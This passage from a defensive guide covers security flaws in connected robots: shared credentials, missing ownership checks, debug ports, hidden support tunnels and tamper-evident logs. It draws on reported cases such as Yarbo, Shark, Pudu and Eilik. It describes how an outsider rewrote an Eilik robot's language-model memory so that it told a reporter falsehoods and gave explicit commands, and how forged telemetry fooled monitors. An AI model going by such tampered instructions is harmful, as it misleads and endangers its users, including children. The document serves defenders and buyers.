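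Long serial numbers can't replace the rule, because the robots broadcast them. Romo serial numbers have 14 digits, but the broker sent out thousands of them. When The Verge gave Azdoufal the number of a colleague's review unit, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home.

The wildcard rule also becomes more dangerous as a fleet grows. If each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of having its certificate extracted and misused, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one such theft in a fleet of 10,000 is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63% a year. Under the wildcard rule, that is the chance of a fleet-wide compromise, and it rises above 99% with 50,000 robots. Under the per-robot rule, the maker of 10,000 robots would lose one certificate a year on average, and each theft would compromise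 one robot's connection.

Some credentials still have to reach many robots. The service that sends out orders must be able to publish to every order topic, so its credential should never leave the maker's servers and should not permit reading camera data or installing software. The maker can also divide the fleet among separate brokers. If ten brokers each serve 1,000 robots and each use a different service credential, the theft of one credential exposes 1,000 robots.

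A certificate from a Shark vacuum worked only in one region of the company's cloud. That cloud runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which groups its data centres into 39 isolated regions, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). But 1.5 million vacuums were visible in a single region, so this restriction did little to limit the damage.

### Yarbo's shared login and the flaw behind it

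Makers sometimes fix the credential without adding the missing rule that limits it to one robot. Yarbo, whose yard robots had the hidden backdoor described earlier, had both faults. Every copy of its phone app contained the same login for the company's brokers. The record of the flaw, CVE-2026-10557, appeared on 12 June 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure Use of Hard-coded Credentials* (2026) that anyone could extract the login from the app and read live data from Yarbo's entire global fleet. With a robot's serial number, they could also send it commands.

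Deleting the shared login and giving each customer a personal one would not have been enough. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure Missing Authorization* (2026) covers a separate flaw, CVE-2026-7368, in which the cloud did not check which robots a login was entitled to use. Anyone with a valid credential, personal or shared, could read every robot's data, including the serial numbers needed to send commands. In a fleet with 10,000 owners, each of the 10,000 personal logins would have given this access, so an attacker would only have had to buy a robot or steal one owner's password.

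Adding the rule but keeping the shared login would also have failed. If every customer logs in with the same name and password, the broker cannot distinguish between customers, so any rule must allow access to all the robots or none. A maker with both faults has to issue separate identities before writing the rule.

It also has to switch off the shared login at the broker, because old copies of the app still contain it and so do the records of anyone who extracted it earlier. Doing so disconnects every customer who has not updated, which justifies announcing a deadline but not leaving the login active.

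Yarbo told users to install app version 3.17.4 or later and said its May 2026 server update would enforce the missing check without any action by owners. The June record still described that enforcement as a future event, so owners have reason to want confirmation that it happened. The missing check has the lower severity score, 8.6 against 9.3, because an attacker needs a valid login to exploit it, but that is a weak barrier when anyone can become a customer. CISA listed no known exploitation of the shared login when it published the record.

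### Checking ownership on every request

Broker rules alone are not enough, because orders from phone apps and fleet websites often reach the broker through the maker's server, which publishes them with its own powerful credential. The broker then cannot identify the customer behind an order, so before publishing it, the server has to check that the customer is allowed to control that robot.

When a restaurant manager sends robot 0417 to table 12, the server first verifies that the manager's token, the string of characters the app received at login, is genuine and current. It then looks up which account the token belongs to, checks that the account may use robot 0417, and finally checks that the account's role includes sending robots on jobs. The server must get the account from the token, because a sender could change an account number written in the request.

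Every type of request needs this check, including requests that only list robots or show past jobs. Developers often protect the command that moves the robot but forget the job history. One dependable method is to include the account in the database search, so that the server looks for robot 0417 only among the manager's own robots. If the robot belongs to someone else, the server finds nothing and gives the same reply as for a number that does not exist. A distinct "not yours" reply would let a stranger work out which serial numbers are in use.

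Pudu Robotics, a large Chinese maker of restaurant, cleaning and delivery robots, had omitted the ownership check. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, by the pseudonymous researcher BobDaHacker (2025), reports a finding from 12 August 2025 that Pudu's servers checked whether a token was valid but not what its holder was allowed to do. Any account could send robots to new destinations, change their names and settings, and list the robots in a given store. A single request for job histories could cover up to 20,000 stores, and the server did not limit how often requests could be made. Almost every type of request had the same fault, which suggests that Pudu never built the check, rather than that developers occasionally forgot to apply it.

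The researcher also speculates in the post that someone with this access could have made robots divert hospital medicines and carry documents out of offices. The post's figure of hundreds of thousands of robots in service is also a guess.

BobDaHacker first accused Pudu of ignoring emails for weeks, until the researcher wrote to big customers such as the Japanese restaurant group Skylark. The researcher withdrew that accusation on 3 September 2025, after a video call with the company. The first emails had never reached the people responsible. Pudu had started work as soon as it saw the report through other channels, replied when a fix was nearly ready, and released the fix two days later. It has since set up an email address for security reports, which might have saved two weeks had it existed earlier.

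### Reading, driving and running system commands

Owning a robot should not give someone every right over it. A restaurant's night manager may need to see where the robots are and send them to tables, but never needs to run commands on their operating systems. A maker's support engineer may need fault reports but not the camera feed. For each account and robot, a server can grant at least three rights separately: reading data, driving, and running system commands.

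The right to read should be divided further, because leaking live video is much more serious than leaking battery levels. DJI's partial repair shows that these rights can be separated. By the time of the demonstration on 10 February, DJI had blocked Azdoufal from steering the review unit, watching its camera or listening to its microphone, but he could still read its status and its map of the home.

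System commands should travel by a separate route that has its own credentials and is closed to ordinary customers. Shark mixed system commands with ordinary settings. Each vacuum had a state document in the cloud, a shared record of its settings and pending instructions, and software on the vacuum ran text from one field of that document with root access. Anyone who could change a vacuum's ordinary settings could therefore take over its operating system. Limiting each credential to one robot would have stopped strangers, but a thief with an owner's credential would still have had root access to that owner's vacuum.

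Settings that change how a robot behaves belong with system commands, even if they look harmless. Energize Lab, a Chinese company, sells small talking robots called Eilik and Eiliko. They send speech to servers in Beijing, where a language model composes the answer, so the robot's voice, memory and personality are all settings on a server. In October 2026, Azdoufal reported that some of these cloud functions required no login. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-105038, let anyone change the AI model that controlled a robot, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, and received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A per-robot rule cannot work without a login, because the server cannot check whether the person making a request owns the robot.

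A reporter for The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then rewrote the robot's memory remotely. The robot called the reporter Martha, claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted that the Earth was flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit commands. More than 31,000 of the profiles on Energize Lab's servers belonged to children.

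Azdoufal could search the fleet's conversation database and retrieve what strangers had said. TechSpot reports a total of 13 million conversations and Cybernews about 8.3 million. His claim that an attacker could alter every robot at once, however, is an inference from tests on a few devices. The figure of 68,000 robots is an upper estimate. Company data that he obtained put production at about 171,000, of which between 61,500 and 68,000 had connected to the cloud within the past year.

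Energize Lab did not answer journalists at first. It later apologised, closed outside access, disabled the interface for remotely changing the robots' answers and suspended their long-term memory, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*. Customers lost a feature they had paid for because the company had not protected it with a login.

Cybernews reports that attackers had already compromised an Energize Lab server in March 2026, through a Pakistani college's website on the same server. Azdoufal judged that they were one permission check away from replacing the robots' software, though he found no evidence that they had done so.

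### The two-robot test

An owner cannot discover a missing rule by using the app, which lists only the owner's robots whatever the server would allow. The test that exposes it needs two robots that the tester owns, or has permission to use:

1. Register robot A and robot B to different accounts. If one account owns both, the server is right to let it command both, and the result means nothing.
2. From B's own account, send B a harmless command, such as flashing a light. This confirms that the command works.
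3. Send B the same command with A's credential, and request B's status with it too. The server should refuse both.
4. Watch robot B as well as the reply. In version 3.1.1 of MQTT, which is still common, a broker has no way to tell a sender that it refused a message. It may acknowledge the message and discard it, or drop the connection.
5. Repeat with the roles reversed.

The tester should try both the accounts that people log in with and the certificates inside the robots. Reaching a certificate may mean opening the robot, so a buyer can ask the maker to supply one for testing or to run the test while the buyer watches. Step 3 should use B's exact topic name, because a wildcard subscription on a live service would deliver strangers' data to the tester. The maker should try wildcards on a separate test system.

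The Shark research followed the same pattern. The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, took a certificate from one vacuum he had bought and used it to run commands with root access on a second model he also owned. He then watched live video from the second robot's camera, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

The evidence for the larger numbers is weaker. Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers in one AWS region, and 673,816 (44%) of those vacuums replied to a probe in a way that indicated they supported remote commands. He did not break into them, and a real command might have failed on some. The count also leaves out vacuums in other regions and any vulnerable ones that were switched off that day. The figure is still a reasonable estimate of how many robots one thief could have reached in that region.

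CyberInsider reports that an older firmware version on another Shark vacuum had stricter permissions, so two robots of that type might have passed the test. Their owners would still have been at risk because the sender's permissions determined whether a command was allowed. A thief who had a certificate with loose permissions could therefore send commands to a vacuum whose own certificate was strict. A fair test uses a pair from each model and each production batch, and tries each robot as the sender.

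tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja, Shark's parent company, on 1 March 2026 and published it on 13 July. The company patched it on 20 July, according to Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, and told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability.

In the Romo case, Azdoufal clearly received status reports from thousands of strangers' vacuums, and floor plans from at least some. The camera access was much narrower in practice, and nobody showed video from an unwitting stranger's home. Azdoufal showed The Verge live video from his own Romo without entering its PIN, and said he had tested remote viewing with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French technology executive who tried a limited version of the tool, said he could watch his own Romo's camera before he had paired the robot with the app.

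DJI acknowledged a "theoretical potential" for outsiders to see live video. It attributed nearly all the activity it found to researchers testing their own devices, but did not explain a handful of possible exceptions. In a later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused customer data. The post also lists three security certifications that the Romo holds, without saying when it earned them. A buyer would still want to see the two-robot test, whatever those certifications covered.

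### Keeping the rules strict

A fix can pass the test on one server and fail on another. DJI deployed its first patch on 8 February but, by its own account, had not applied it to every server. It told The Verge that it had resolved the issue about half an hour before Azdoufal's demonstration. A second update on 10 February reached the remaining servers, and by the next morning his tool could not connect to any robot, including his own. A maker should repeat the two-robot test on every server and in every region before it announces a fix.

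When someone sells a vacuum or a restaurant returns a leased robot, the server has to remove the old account's rights to it. Many brokers check permission only when a client subscribes, so a former owner whose app is still connected may keep receiving the robot's data. The server should close those connections when the robot is transferred, and a factory reset should remove the old owner on the server as well as on the robot. A tester can check this with the same two accounts by transferring robot B while the old owner's app is open and seeing whether the app stops receiving the robot's status reports.

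Loose rules also often return when a maker adds features. Video calls, for instance, need new topics, which a strict rule blocks until someone grants access. Under a deadline, the quickest way to grant it is with a wildcard. The maker can have its release system reject any rule with a wildcard in place of the serial number unless a named engineer approves the exception.

Tightening the rules on a fleet already in service takes more care, because some legitimate functions may depend on the wide access. A family may share one vacuum between several accounts, or a building's lift controller may need the position of every robot on site. The maker can test the new rule against a few weeks of recorded broker traffic, list the requests it would have refused and separate the legitimate ones from the accidental ones. It can then switch on the rule for a small group of robots and watch for machines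 that connect but stop receiving orders. The lift controller should get its own identity, with permission only to read the positions of the robots in that building.

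## Securing maintenance ports and remote support access

Broker permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen certificate, but they don't protect the certificate inside the robot. The researcher tokay0 took a certificate from a Shark vacuum through the serial console on its mainboard, where the startup process was only weakly locked, and read the vacuum's key from its storage, according to CraftedSignal's *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Allows Region-Wide Remote Control and Data Theft* (2026). With that key he could reach other people's vacuums without opening another one.

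### What each port gives away

*Smart Home Security & Privacy* (Giese, 2021) uses as an example a robot vacuum with a four-core processor and 512 megabytes of memory. Its developers needed connectors for loading software and watching it run, and makers often leave these working because technicians use them for repairs.

| Port | Ordinary use | What it can give someone with an hour alone with the robot |
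|---|---|---|
| USB | Loading software or maps, connecting a laptop | A command line with root access, if the factory left its debugging service on |
| Ethernet | Connecting a service laptop or extra sensors | The robot's internal network, which may carry camera data and motor commands |
| Serial console, a few metal pads on the circuit board | Reading startup messages and logging in | A login prompt with a factory password, or a chance to interfere with startup |
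| Chip-debug pins (JTAG or SWD) | Testing boards in the factory | The contents of the processor's memory, including keys in use |
| Removable storage, such as an SD card | Replacing the system after a fault | A complete copy of the software, maps, Wi-Fi password and credentials |

Copying an SD card takes a few minutes, while chip-debug work takes equipment and practice. Copying storage chips soldered to the board falls between the two in difficulty. Ethernet is easy to overlook because the socket may be on the outside, where an attacker can reach it without opening the robot. Laskov notes that one of Laflamme's two routes to root access on Unitree's G1 humanoid could start at the Ethernet socket.

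A debugging service can also be open to the network. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes the Hookii Neomow, a robot mower whose debugging service gave root access without a login. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Every mower also contained the same broker login, and the broker's administrator account still had its default password. Starting from one mower, the testers listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could command any of them.

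Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did this with an AI agent that started with only the product's name and access to the mower, although people guided it. They published the tests in March 2026 and reached much the same conclusion about AI tools as Lichtenberg did from the DJI Romo case, though several of them work for the company that built the agent.

A maker can look for shared secrets by copying the storage of two robots of the same model and comparing the copies. Any password or secret key that appears in both will work on both, and probably on the rest of the fleet. According to GCVE (2025), ECOVACS mowers and vacuums encrypted Bluetooth messages with one fixed key, which this check would have found. It would not have found Shark's fault, which only the two-robot test exposes.

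### Locking the ports and issuing service logins

Most robot processors contain fuses, microscopic one-time switches that the factory can blow to turn off chip debugging permanently. The maker can also remove the login prompt from the serial console and turn off USB debugging. Many makers hesitate to take these steps because their engineers need a way into robots that customers return. Some chips can instead keep the debug port locked until it receives a signed request naming that particular chip.

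These locks tend to fail because the factory skips the locking step for one batch or ships a batch with the engineers' version of the software. An inspector should therefore test one robot of each hardware version, taken from ordinary stock rather than prepared by the maker. If the maker has closed a port only in software, anyone who can alter that software may be able to reopen it.

In a sound design, each technician has a personal account with the maker. Before working on a robot, the technician asks the maker's server for access. The server checks the repair ticket and signs a small file that names the technician, the robot and an expiry time, perhaps four hours away. A stolen file therefore gives access to only that robot until the expiry time. The robot checks the signature with a public key installed at the factory, so the login works even when its Wi-Fi has failed. If the robot has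 no reliable clock, it can issue a random number that the signed file must contain, and end the session after a set running time.

Makers that prefer passwords sometimes calculate each robot's password from its serial number. This is safe if the calculation has the form

password = H(K, serial number)

where H is a function that nobody can run backwards and K is a long secret that never leaves the maker's servers. The robot needs only enough information to check its own password. If the robot's software contains K, or uses a formula with no secret at all, one opened robot gives away every password in the fleet. Yarbo (2026), in its plan for replacing a shared password, promised to derive each robot's credentials from its identity, a description that fits both the safe version and the unsafe one.

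### Protecting keys, storage and startup

A security chip is a separate processor that generates a secret key and never releases it. When the robot connects to the broker, the chip signs the handshake and returns only the signature. A thief who copies the robot's entire storage therefore doesn't get the key.

A thief with root access can still use the chip to sign data while controlling the robot. A chip would have stopped tokay0 from copying the Shark key to a laptop, but he could still have used the opened vacuum to send commands to the others, because the servers would have accepted them. The chips can also have flaws. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had found one in Caliptra, an open-source security-chip design, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it now has a patch.

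Encrypted storage protects data such as maps, recordings and the Wi-Fi password when someone removes the card or reads the chip directly. A delivery robot may restart with nobody present to enter a password, so it must hold the decryption key itself. Usually, a security chip releases the key only if the robot has started with approved software. After that, any program with root access can read the data. Keeping the key unencrypted in the same storage provides almost no protection, because anyone who copies the storage also gets the key.

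Both measures rely on secure boot, which prevents a robot from starting with altered software. Each stage of startup checks the next:

1. The processor begins with a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. Fuses in the chip hold a fingerprint of the maker's public key.
2. This program loads the bootloader, which prepares the hardware, and checks the maker's signature on it.
3. The bootloader checks the signature on the core of the operating system. It also compares the version number with a counter that can only go up, so that nobody can reinstall an old, genuine version with a known flaw.
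4. The core checks each block of the remaining system software against a signed list of fingerprints as it reads it.

If one stage of a robot's startup goes unchecked, it can defeat the checks made at earlier stages. Settings files often go unchecked because the robot has to be able to change them, so the maker can't sign them in advance. If a startup program runs commands from such a file, an intruder who has changed the file can regain root access after every restart.

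A checksum can detect accidental damage to software, but it cannot replace a digital signature because anyone who changes the software can recalculate it. IOActive found that a Hypershell exoskeleton protected its software only with a 16-bit checksum. According to CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, some ECOVACS vacuums and their docks used a built-in key and accepted code without an integrity check, so an attacker could send them malicious updates.

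*Vacuums in the Cloud*, by Ullrich, Classen and colleagues, describes a way around secure boot on connected vacuums from Neato and Vorwerk, which the makers had deliberately hardened against tampering. If the fault lies in the first program the processor runs, the maker can't patch it in robots already sold. Such protection still makes the first break-in more difficult, but a maker should plan for one robot being compromised.

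Anyone with a spare robot and the maker's help can test secure boot. The maker changes one byte of the signed system software in storage, and the robot should either switch to an intact copy or refuse to start. Then the maker tries to load an older signed version, which the robot should also refuse.

Secure boot only confirms who signed the software. If the maker's own software contains a backdoor, it will pass this check and load every time the robot starts.

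### Yarbo's tunnel

A remote support tunnel gives much the same access as a serial console, but nobody has to open the robot's case. An engineer connects to the maker's relay server and selects a robot, and the relay passes the engineer's traffic through the tunnel to that robot's login prompt. The only barriers are the relay's own checks and the robot's login.

Yarbo's $5,000 yard robots mow lawns or clear snow. Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, studied their software in March and April 2026 and found an undocumented tunnel to a root login. Owners could not turn the tunnel off, and it survived factory resets and ordinary updates, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026). It restarted automatically, according to Clubic's *Tondeuse robot piratée* (2026), and a file monitor could restore deleted parts. Yarbo later said it had built the monitor to protect important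 files from accidental deletion.

Every robot with this software also had the same administrator password. An owner with the skill to change it was protected only until the next update, which restored the original. According to Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026), the nine-character password was stored in readable form in one of the system's components. To log in to a particular robot, an attacker needed this password and the robot's serial number, and serial numbers followed a predictable pattern.

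The tunnel's severity score of 7.2 out of 10 understates how serious the flaw was, because it is based on the assumption that an attacker must already have a privileged login. Yarbo supplied that login with every robot. The password has a separate record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), with a score of 9.8, so a buyer who read only the tunnel's record would not learn that the login came with the robot.

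In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, the journalist Hollister (2026) describes how Makris demonstrated the takeover from Germany. Makris first interrupted a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York, then steered it and watched through its camera. In a separate test, Hollister lay on the ground at the home of Matt Petach, a Yarbo owner, apparently in the Silicon Valley area. Makris drove Petach's robot, which weighs about 200 pounds (90 kilograms), onto Hollister's chest and then backed it off. The blades were off, and the robot moved in reverse so that its treads would reach Hollister first.

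Some later accounts misreport the demonstrations. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* merges the two, and Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) places Makris himself under the mower. Makris tested only reverse movement under remote control, and nothing stopped the robot from climbing onto a person in that direction. This is not enough to support Kaspersky's conclusion that the robot has no built-in protection against running into things.

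The claim about the emergency stop also rests on Makris's word, as Hollister did not report a test of it. Makris told Hollister that an attacker can send a command that releases the robot's red button after someone presses it. If Makris is right, the button only puts the robot's software into a stopped state, which other software can cancel. With a proper emergency stop, only a person at the machine can restore power to the motors.

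Makris could also retrieve owners' email addresses, home coordinates and Wi-Fi passwords. Another owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that the passwords Hollister showed him were his. Petach, a retired network architect, had put his robot on an isolated guest network, which protected his other devices, but Makris still drove the robot. Makris may not have needed the tunnel to drive it, because Yarbo's broker also accepted commands from people who did not own the robot. The tunnel also made it possible to reprogram the robot. The two faults needed separate repairs. According to CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec independently reported the shared broker login.

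Published counts of affected robots differ by almost a factor of two. Fox News and Kaspersky give about 6,000, the figure in Makris's written report, while Information Age gives more than 11,000. Hollister saw a map of about 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe, and reports that Makris was tracking over 11,000 worldwide. The written report probably gives an earlier count, and the tracker kept adding robots as they connected. Both figures leave out robots that never came online. Sims, in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*, adds that the data came from connected robots with recent software, so those with older software may also be missing. The larger figure better indicates how many robots an intruder could have found, though Makris showed control of only a few.

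### The Go1 tunnel

A year earlier, Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found a tunnel in Unitree's Go1, a four-legged robot that sells for less than $4,000. The tunnel started when the robot detected an internet connection, and it ran through CloudSail, a remote-access service from another Chinese company, Zhexi Technology. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*, anyone with the service's key could open a tunnel to any connected robot and watch its cameras without a login. If the owner had not changed the default passwords on the robot's onboard computer, the intruder could also take full control and get into the local network.

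Yarbo's shared secret was a password inside each robot, whereas Unitree's was a management key for the service that connected its robots. This made Unitree's tunnel easier to close. The company shut down the service, which ended that route into every robot without requiring an update, although the default passwords remained. Far fewer robots were at risk at that moment than in Yarbo's case. Service records listed 1,919 devices that had connected at some time, of which two were still active. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*.

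Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the key, that newer models had a more secure version, and that many robots on the market have such tunnels. Even if all of that is true, one stolen key should not give access to every robot. The researchers could not tell whether Unitree had intended surveillance, and Makris told Axios that it might be plain sloppiness. The intent matters little to an operator, because the robot was equally accessible to attackers either way.

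### Whether makers should keep remote access

Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April 2026. The company told him that remote access was a deliberate feature for solving faults quickly, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. He published on 7 May, before any fix, reasoning that Yarbo had built the access on purpose and saw nothing to repair. Early publication warned owners but also gave attackers the details while the robots were still vulnerable.

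Yarbo accepted the main findings, temporarily disabled the tunnels and reset the root passwords, but it still intended to keep remote access. The Verge (2026) reports that on 8 May the company planned to limit the tunnel to authorized staff, require the owner's permission for each session, and record who had connected and why. Yarbo argued that support staff often can't get to a robot, and that without remote diagnosis they would take longer to resolve safety and connection problems. Some customers shared this concern, and one asked on the forum where Yarbo (2026) posted its statement whether the changes would delay help for a broken robot. For the operator of 500 robots at 60 sites, a remote login can save a day's travel, and losing it could leave a dangerous brake fault undiagnosed for longer.

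Makris objected that Yarbo put the tunnel on every robot, gave owners no way to disable it and restored it if they removed it. He and Finisterre had already argued in the Go1 case that the user should decide whether such access exists, and that installing it without telling the user is bad practice even if nobody abuses it. Consent and audit records don't fully answer this, because they control Yarbo's honest employees, but an intruder with a stolen staff login or control of the relay would skip the consent screen if the robot did not enforce it. The connection would also stay available between support sessions, when the owner has no use for it.

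On 11 May Yarbo changed its plan, and co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann said there would be no remote access unless the owner chose it (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*). A setup script might stay on the robot, but it would do nothing until the owner started it, and would then create a temporary, single-use tunnel. Owners would normally try sending a log file first. This design is better because it removes the permanent opening and keeps most of the benefit that Yarbo had defended. Operators should also ask that the robot itself enforce the tunnel's time limit, that each engineer have a personal login, and that the motors stay off during a root session unless someone is standing beside the machine.

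Yarbo is giving each robot a unique root password and will not tell owners what it is. This closes the old vulnerability but also prevents owners from inspecting the robot's system, so they will struggle to verify the change. Kohlmann said Makris might be able to check the work. On 2 July, after two software updates, Kaspersky still could not establish whether Yarbo had fixed everything.

An operator can find some evidence that remote support is really off by checking the router's log while the robot is idle. The log should show connections only to servers that the maker has listed. AHA! also advises watching for unexpected outgoing connections. An unlisted address is a good reason to isolate the robot, but an ordinary-looking log doesn't prove that the tunnel is gone, because the tunnel could share a server with legitimate traffic or start only on command. A stronger test is to ask the maker's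 engineers to connect while support is off, with an independent tester watching both ends.

### Who may open a robot

Locked ports also shut out owners and independent repairers. daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* summarises the account of an engineer whose vacuum stopped working after he blocked the servers that collected its data. He gained root access through an open debug port, found remote-access software and traces of a command that had disabled the vacuum, and got it working offline. Only his side of the story is public. If it is accurate, an open port that a security review would list as a fault let him repair his own vacuum.

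Makers have reasons to lock their robots. A hotel guest or night cleaner could open a robot, plant software and put it back, and the next user would not notice. A repairer who changes a speed limit could injure a bystander. But owners need a way to keep a robot running after its maker closes or stops supporting it, and outside researchers need to open robots to find faults. The work on Shark and Yarbo began when people examined products and software that the makers considered finished.

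Much of the conflict between makers and owners over opening robots comes from secrets shared across many robots. If opening one robot exposes 10,000 others, the maker can reasonably argue that no owner should open one, since the risk falls on strangers. Once each robot holds only its own credentials and the servers limit what those can reach, opening it mainly affects that robot and the people around it, so the owner has a much stronger claim to decide whether to open it.

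A maker can let owners unlock a robot to run unsigned software. The owner confirms ownership through an account and presses a button inside the case. The robot then erases its maps, recordings, passwords and certificate before it accepts the software, so a thief cannot unlock a stolen robot to read its data. An unlocked robot shows a warning every time it starts. The maker's servers treat it as modified and stop sending it fleet commands. If the robot is leased, the right to unlock it belongs to the leasing company, and a restaurant using it would have to ask the company.

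Most repairs need much less access than this. Someone replacing a wheel motor has to read the fault codes, fit the part and run a calibration, so the operator could give any repair shop it trusts a short-lived service login limited to those tasks. These logins stop working if the maker closes and its signing system shuts down. A purchase contract can cover that by requiring a way to unlock each robot individually before the servers shut down. Publishing the maker's signing key instead would let anyone sign software for every robot of that model still in use.

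## Recording and detecting intrusions

If a robot drives off with no job to do, its operator can find out who sent the command and how they got in only if the robot and its servers were keeping records at the time. Yarbo promised to log its engineers' remote sessions only after Andreas Makris exposed its support tunnel, and it planned to introduce the logging gradually. This suggests that it had no complete record of earlier sessions, in which case it cannot tell owners who used the tunnel before May 2026.

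### What to record

Every log entry needs the time, the robot's serial number, the account or credential, the network address and the result. Refused requests matter as much as successful ones, because an intruder often fails several times before getting in.

| Event | Details to keep | Question it answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Login, successful or failed | Account, credential, network address | Who got in, and did someone try many passwords first? |
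| Command | Sender, and whether it came by app, website, touchscreen or local controller | Did staff, scheduling software or a stranger send the robot there? |
| Change of controller | Old and new holder of the lease | Who was driving when the robot hit someone? |
| Setting change | Old value, new value, account | Did the robot have its normal speed limit and safety zones? |
| Software change | Version, fingerprint of the files, where they came from | Was the robot running the maker's software? |
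| Port or case opening | Which port, which service login | Could someone have copied the robot's credentials? |
| Emergency stop and release | Button or account, both times | Who stopped the robot, and who let it move again? |
| Restart | Cause, version loaded, time since the last entry | Did the battery fail, or did someone switch the robot off to work on it? |

Operators tend to overlook setting changes. *CAI* (2025), a paper on an AI security tool, describes a forensic check of a MiR-100 transport robot that found evidence that an attacker had disabled its protective stop zones, the areas in which an obstacle makes the robot halt. An investigator can see from the settings that the zones are off, but without a record of the old value, the account that made the change and the time, can't tell whether an intruder disabled them or a technician did so to keep the robot from stopping.

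The broker and the maker's servers should keep their own logs, because comparing them with the robot's log shows how a command arrived. If robot 0417 lists an order that the broker never delivered, the order came over Bluetooth, the local network or a maintenance port. Some events leave only indirect traces. If a thief removes the storage card while the robot is off, the log shows only a restart after an unexplained gap.

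Developers sometimes log whole requests to save effort, which copies login tokens into the log. Anyone who can read the log can use those tokens, so the software should remove them before writing each log entry.

### Exposing a deleted entry

An intruder who reaches the log will want to remove the entries about the break-in. A hash chain makes that visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

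fingerprint of entry n = H(text of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Suppose robot 0417 writes four entries one night. Real fingerprints are much longer than the invented ones here.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, docked and charging | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 02:14, service login by account T88 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 02:16, speed limit raised from 1 to 2 metres per second | 7be2 | 19d0 |
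| 4 | 02:20, restart | 19d0 | c35f |

If the intruder deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains 7be2, but the entry now before it has the fingerprint a41c. The intruder can change entry 3 to contain a41c, but that gives entry 3 a new fingerprint, which doesn't match the one stored in entry 4. Rewriting entry 4 as well repairs the chain but changes the last fingerprint from c35f, so anyone who noted c35f earlier can see that the log has changed.

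Detecting tampering therefore depends on that outside copy. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for biosecurity software, points out that someone with full control of the log can rewrite it from any point and recalculate the chain. Deleting the latest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. A second party needs to hold both the latest hash and the number of entries.

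Signing log entries with the key in the robot's security chip proves their origin, because nobody can insert entries in the robot's name from elsewhere. An older scheme, which Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999, protects past entries even when an intruder takes the robot's current key. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a robot that authenticates each entry with a key, derives the next key with a one-way function, and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at entry 500 cannot recover the key for entry 499. But a checker has to derive every key in order from the first, so a robot that logs heavily should start a new chain each day.

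The checker in that scheme also holds the starting key and could use it to forge entries. Logcrypt, a later design that *VCT* (2026) summarises, lets outsiders verify a log without relying on a private checker.

Robots should send security entries to the server immediately, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. In the example, the server would have entry 2 before the person using account T88 had time to tamper with it. With hourly batches, the intruder would have up to an hour to destroy the evidence. Robots that spend long periods offline need some storage that nobody can overwrite. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) recommends non-rewritable hardware even for a system designed to protect earlier entries.

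Who keeps the copy also matters. Amazon's CloudTrail protects its customers' logs with fingerprints, but the customers have to trust Amazon, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that such trust fails when the log's operator is a party to the dispute. A robot maker is in that position after its robot injures someone. It can send each robot's latest fingerprint to the customer every hour, which reveals nothing about the log's contents. For 5,000 robots and 32-byte fingerprints, this comes to less than 4 megabytes a day.

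### What an intruder with root access can still do

Hash chains and signatures do not protect entries that a robot writes after an intruder gains root access. The intruder can stop the logging program, or leave it running and feed it false events, which the robot will chain and sign correctly. A valid chain therefore proves only that nobody changed the entries after the robot wrote them.

Forged data can hide an intrusion from both the operator and automatic checks. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), researchers took over a robot doing a pick-and-place task while the operator's display continued to show normal work, and they succeeded in every trial. Four automatic checks failed to flag the forged data in 98%, 100%, 95% and 87% of trials. An operator therefore needs evidence from something the intruder doesn't control, such as a lift controller's record of which robot the lift carried.

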